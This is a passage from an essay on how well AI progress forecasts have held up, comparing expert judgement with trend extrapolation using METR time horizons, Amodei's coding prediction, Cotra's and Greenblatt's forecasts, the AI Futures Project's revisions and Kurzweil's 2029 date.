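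Anthropic itself came much closer to the prediction. In October 2025, Amodei said it had come true there and at some companies that work with Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as much code as in 2024. If they wrote no more by hand than their entire output in 2024, AI must have written at least seven-eighths of the code, or about 88%. A share of 90% is plausible for that quarter, but the quarter began more than six months after the deadline.

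The share also depends on what counts as written by AI. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 lines in a week and its users throw away 6,000. Of the 4,000 they keep, they edit 1,000, and they type another 1,000 themselves. If only untouched lines count, AI wrote 60% of the finished code and Amodei would be wrong. If edited lines count too, AI wrote 80% and he would be nearly right. If the share is of all the code produced that week, including the discarded lines, AI wrote 91% and he would be right.

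Real companies have the same difficulty. In June 2024, Google's researchers reported that AI helped complete 50% of code characters, with pasted text left out of the total. That October, Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. A reader who treated the two figures as a trend would conclude that Google was using less AI.

Amodei appears to have been right about the direction of change, roughly right about his own company, though perhaps some months too early, and wrong about everyone else. Even at Anthropic, an AI that wrote 90% of the code would be doing far less than 90% of the work. By the company's own index, Claude led only 26% of its research and development in August 2026.

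### Why judgement goes wrong

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth in their heads. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people an invented pollution index with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years and asked for its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the last, so the answer is around 22,000. Most answers were less than a tenth of that. Someone who assumed linear growth might add the latest yearly increase of 93 five times and get 613. In later experiments by Wagenaar and Timmers, showing people more data points did not improve their answers.

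The bias also appears outside the laboratory, and warnings can reduce it. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans perceived the growth of coronavirus cases as closer to linear than it was. Participants told to avoid this error gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing.

Some of the AI experts' answers in LEAP show a similar pattern, even though these experts understand exponential growth. In spring 2026, the longest tasks that AI completed with 80% success on METR's test took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's first estimate of the pace. METR's newer estimate of 4.3 months would have given nearly six hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

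The same experts did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so their answers imply that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to between two and a half and three years. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the milestone already looks close. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be just under eight hours if it is the same fraction of its 50% horizon as Mythos Preview's was.

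Exponential growth bias can't explain every wrong forecast. MATH scores could not have grown exponentially for long, because a test score can't exceed 100%. The forecasters didn't foresee how quickly a score can go from very low to very high once models can do that kind of problem at all.

Anchoring is another known weakness. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The years printed in a survey could also act as anchors. Grace and colleagues usually offered 10, 20 and 50 years, which may suggest to respondents that 50 years is a reasonable wait. This would help explain why people given fixed years predicted later dates than people given fixed probabilities, although the researchers did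 not test this.

Forecasters of AGI also get almost no chance to learn from their mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research which found that experts do better when they repeat a task, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 2010 that AGI would arrive in 2040 has had no result to learn from and may never make another such forecast. Undefined milestones make this worse, because the forecaster can always say that the real one has yet to come.

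The two also distinguished between "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, and "insight", which depends on a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. A mathematician and a language model solved it fourteen years later, and the forecasts made in 2023 were wrong by more than two decades.

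### What judgement can add

A person may know about a change before it affects the data used to fit a trend. Someone who knew in 2024 that the leading companies were training reasoning models had reason to expect faster progress than METR's seven-month doubling time implies. Some forecasters start from a trend and adjust it for this kind of knowledge.

Such information can be broadly right even when its details are wrong. LEAP members who gave AI a high chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. He apparently meant Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis instead, and that AI came from a competitor, but the members who took his remark as a sign of what was coming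 made the better forecast.

Insiders know the most about coming changes, but they often have the most to gain from predicting an early date. Amodei's company sells a product that writes code. His inside knowledge, which public trends in March 2025 could not have provided, probably explains why his prediction for Anthropic came so close. That knowledge was much less useful for predicting how fast other companies would change the way they work.

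Experts can also use judgement to predict milestones that nobody has measured, including AGI. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that models are superior to expert judgement. But a model needs data, and where there is none, the median of many independent answers is probably the best estimate available. Its margin of error is far wider than the survey's headline figure suggests.

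As Sarma and colleagues note, nobody has a track record on AGI, so the obvious way to judge whose forecasts deserve more weight is by their record on shorter-term questions. When the tournament's organisers checked this approach, they found that people who had forecast the first 38 questions well and people who had forecast them badly held much the same range of views on the long-term risks in the tournament, such as human extinction.

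## Do calculated dates do better than expert judgement?

Simple formulas have matched or beaten experts in most fields where researchers have compared the two. The few comparisons on AI are more mixed. Calculations from recent data have come closest to the next year's test results, while calculations from long records have greatly underestimated the pace of progress. Neither method has a track record on milestones like AGI.

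### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as which parolees would offend again. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in nearly half of them, and the clinicians were in eight. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

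Much of that advantage comes from a formula's consistency, since a clinician who sees the same file twice may reach two different conclusions. The exact weight given to each indicator seems to matter less. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula that weights a few sensible indicators equally often beats the experts.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is closer to AI forecasting because it dealt with events over time. Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts. Crude extrapolations did better than most experts, and proper statistical models did better than even the best group.

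Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular and the expert has practised in it with quick feedback. Formulas don't need quick feedback, but they need stable relationships between the inputs and the outcome, and enough past cases to fit. A parole board, for example, has thousands of prisoners whose outcomes are known within a few years.

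AGI will arrive only once, so there are no earlier arrivals to fit a formula to, and nobody knows what time horizon or test score goes with it. A formula for AGI is still consistent, and outsiders can check its arithmetic, but consistency helps little if the formula is wrong. Calculation is better suited to forecasting next year's time horizon, because METR has measured dozens of models and gets a new result every few months. Even that trend has not been stable, as the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. On that evidence, calculation should have some advantage over expert judgement on short-term questions about tests, but not much on the arrival of AGI.

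### Forecasting one number for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted how long the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was then the best model METR had measured, with a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, as Cotra explains in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. She suspected that the pace had picked up, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

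In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. Cotra therefore looked at the model's results on individual tasks. It had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. On 5 March she wrote that ten more months of such progress would probably take the horizon past 100 hours.

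She also had a reason that did not come from trend data. A one-hour task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into shorter pieces. If most long projects split this way, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, and the horizon would start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might itself be a two-month task.

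The table shows three of the other calculations that were possible in early 2026, each starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's revised tasks. The tenfold yearly growth comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which contrasted it with about threefold yearly growth before 2024.

| Forecast | Hours at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | Just under 20 |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 |
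| METR's trend since 2023 (131 days per doubling) | 45 |
| Tenfold growth a year | 67 |
| Cotra's guess in March | Over 100 |
| METR's trend since 2024 (89 days per doubling) | 120 |

In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. One more doubling by New Year would make that about 80. If the year-end figure is 40, the trend since 2023 came closest, and if it is 80, tenfold growth did. Both are calculations from recent data. The trend since 2019, also a calculation, was too low by one to two doublings. Cotra's January adjustment went in the right direction but covered only about a third of the distance to 40 hours on a logarithmic scale. Her March guess looks somewhat too high.

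It would be unfair to conclude much more from this, because the year isn't over and 40 hours is right at Cotra's 80% point, which a well-calibrated forecaster should see exceeded one time in five. The measurement is also uncertain. According to Faisal, most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates. If the horizon is off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a range that includes the old trend's prediction. The calculations also depended on judgement, because anyone making them in January had to decide whether to count the years before 2023.

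### Too fast, then too slow

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. He thought horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, down from about 185 days in 2024, but he thought the model o3 might have caused a one-off jump. He expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

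Greenblatt's trend line turned out to be too slow. It put a one-week horizon in July 2027, one doubling before the two-week horizon, but GPT-6 Astra had a one-week horizon about ten months earlier. In hindsight, a reader who commented under the post was right to ask whether Greenblatt was reading too much into the release of a single model.

Greenblatt made a forecast that others can score. He gave a 25% chance, followed by a question mark, that AI would succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably just under eight hours, which is 4.4 doublings short of a month of work. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take 16 months and end almost exactly on his deadline, so 25% now looks low.

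Greenblatt also described where he disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo. He thought there was a 10% or 15% chance that faster-than-exponential growth would make horizons start to double twice as fast as his 170-day trend before AI reached that milestone. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%. The current pace is about one and a half times as fast as Greenblatt's trend, so the disagreement is still unresolved.

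Calculated dates can miss by more than this. *Think Fast* measured the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, its median prediction was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model nearly saturates the tasks, but even its lower limit of eight minutes is above the figure predicted for 2028. The change came within months, and *Think Fast* did not predict it despite having seven years of data.

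### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project combines calculation and judgement, and has published enough of both for outsiders to follow how its forecasts have changed. It forecasts different milestones, which news reports often confuse. One is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and is what the project usually means by AGI.

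| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Three to five years later than in the project's previous model |
| Around the turn of 2026 | AGI | December 2030 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
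| November 2026 | SAR | Probably during 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across authors) |

The change from 2027 to 2028 came before the scenario *AI 2027* was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the old year because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely one and because changing it would have been annoying. The forecast dates then became later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Part of the last change may come from the project's decision in August to forecast what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

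The biggest cause of the November revision was the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the project, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

A surprise of this size can justify a big change of mind. Suppose a forecaster puts 80% probability on a slow model, under which the result had a 4% chance, and 20% on a fast model, under which it had a 40% chance. After the result, the odds of the slow model against the fast one are 0.8 × 0.04 to 0.2 × 0.4, so the slow model's probability drops to 29%. But nobody observed the 1.7 directly. At the low end of METR's range, where the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.3, AI's part would be about 1.2, which would be much less surprising.

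Frequent revisions can reflect either learning or weak predictive power. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should change the probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date whenever there is news. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change, because the forecaster should then have made it already. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), shows that the amount of movement is also limited. If a probability starts at p, the squared changes should on average add up to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a forecast that starts at 25%, that total is about 0.19. Greenblatt's ten-point cut added 0.01 to his total. Someone who swings between 20% and 60% adds 0.16 each time and soon exceeds the expected total.

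(Median years follow a different rule, because they move later simply when time passes and nothing happens. If the chance is the same every year, the median always stays the same distance away.)

The AI Futures Project is learning from its forecasts. It has revised them in both directions, given its reasons, and published its own miss. But the size of the revisions also shows how accurately it can predict. Its best guess for SAR moved by about a year in under three months, so readers should allow for an error of at least that much in the new one.

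Agreement between methods did not protect the project either. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that calculations from time horizons, programmers' productivity and company revenue all gave basically the same date for full coding automation, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. But all three fed into the same larger model, so they shared its assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

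Even the original scenario is hard to grade, because it can be too slow on one measure and far too fast on another. In August the project judged that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the pace of *AI 2027*. In November it put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. That same month, Naam calculated that the task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Naam was measuring how long a task AI can finish in real work, while Lifland and colleagues were measuring how fast research was going.

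### Kurzweil's 2029

Since the 1990s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, a date that is partly calculated. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology grows exponentially, but people hold an "intuitive linear view" of the future, in which the next decade will bring roughly as much change as the last. Psychologists' experiments with growing series of numbers support his claim about intuition.

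Kurzweil's trend was the amount of computing that $1,000 buys, which he thought was doubling every year. His threshold was the computing capacity of the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection). The projected trend reached that threshold around 2023.

In late 2022, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,599, which is close to $1,000 in 2001 money. It performs about 8 × 10^13 standard operations per second. The threshold is 240 times higher, or about 30 times higher if one counts the less precise 8-bit operations that language models can use. At one doubling a year, the hardware is five to eight years late. The threshold is just as uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not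 that 10^15 operations per second are enough, which the card nearly reaches if 8-bit operations count.

The trend covers only hardware, so Kurzweil had to assume how long AI would take to follow. He assumed that people would develop the right software within some years of hardware becoming cheap, largely by studying how the brain works. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he moved the hardware date to about 2020 but left the AI date at 2029, so the AI date does not follow mechanically from the hardware date. Progress came from training language models on huge amounts of text in data centres that cost billions of dollars, not from copying the brain on a $1,000 machine.

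If AI passes a strict version of Kurzweil's test in 2029, he will have been right about the year, and far closer than most experts of the time. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a Turing test in which judges interview each candidate for two hours. Winning would support his general view that computing power drives AI, but it would not show that the price of a brain's worth of computing is a good way to calculate the date.

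### Starting from the trend and adjusting it

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. If a formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that this person has just broken a leg, the friend's forecast is better. However, experts tend to find too many such exceptions.

A forecaster could combine the methods by writing down what the trend implies, adding each adjustment with its size and reason, giving probabilities, and scoring them later. Cotra's January forecast comes close to this. Because she published both the trend's figure and her own, anyone can check whether the adjustment helped.

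A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% will lower his score by 0.04 if AI research isn't fully automated by 2029, and raise it by 0.16 if it is.

The best evidence for adjusting a formula's forecast comes from business. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) studied over 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies whose staff could change a computer's figure. The changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large changes helped more than small ones, probably because people made them only when they knew something important. Upward changes were often too optimistic. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) found that a plain average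 of a model's forecast and a manager's was more accurate than either alone.

In AI, there is little evidence, and it is mixed. Cotra's adjustment to the trend helped, though it was too small. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted has not happened so far, so the unadjusted trend has done better in that case.

Eli Lifland has twice forecast later dates than the project's model to allow for factors it might have left out. The old model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. He chose 2030, which still seemed to him the better forecast in August 2026. He then added a smaller delay to the new model's dates, and three months later METR's report pointed to earlier dates. Allowing for unknown factors is sensible, but not all of them cause delays.

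Combining calculated dates with expert judgement seems best on general grounds, provided that the adjustments are few and have specific reasons, but there isn't enough evidence from AI to prove it. Two of the forecasts by Cotra, Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and Think Fast have clearly come due. The eight-hour horizon didn't arrive by August 2025, and the seven-minute horizon arrived more than a year early. The forecasts of larger milestones are all unresolved. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast didn't clearly beat a rule that continued the trend, but few of the resolved questions were about AI.

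Even if one method were closer to the truth on three out of four questions, it would take about 30 independent questions to show this reliably. If it were closer on three out of five, it would take about 200. AI forecasters have only a handful of questions, and most of these are about the same chart, so they aren't independent.
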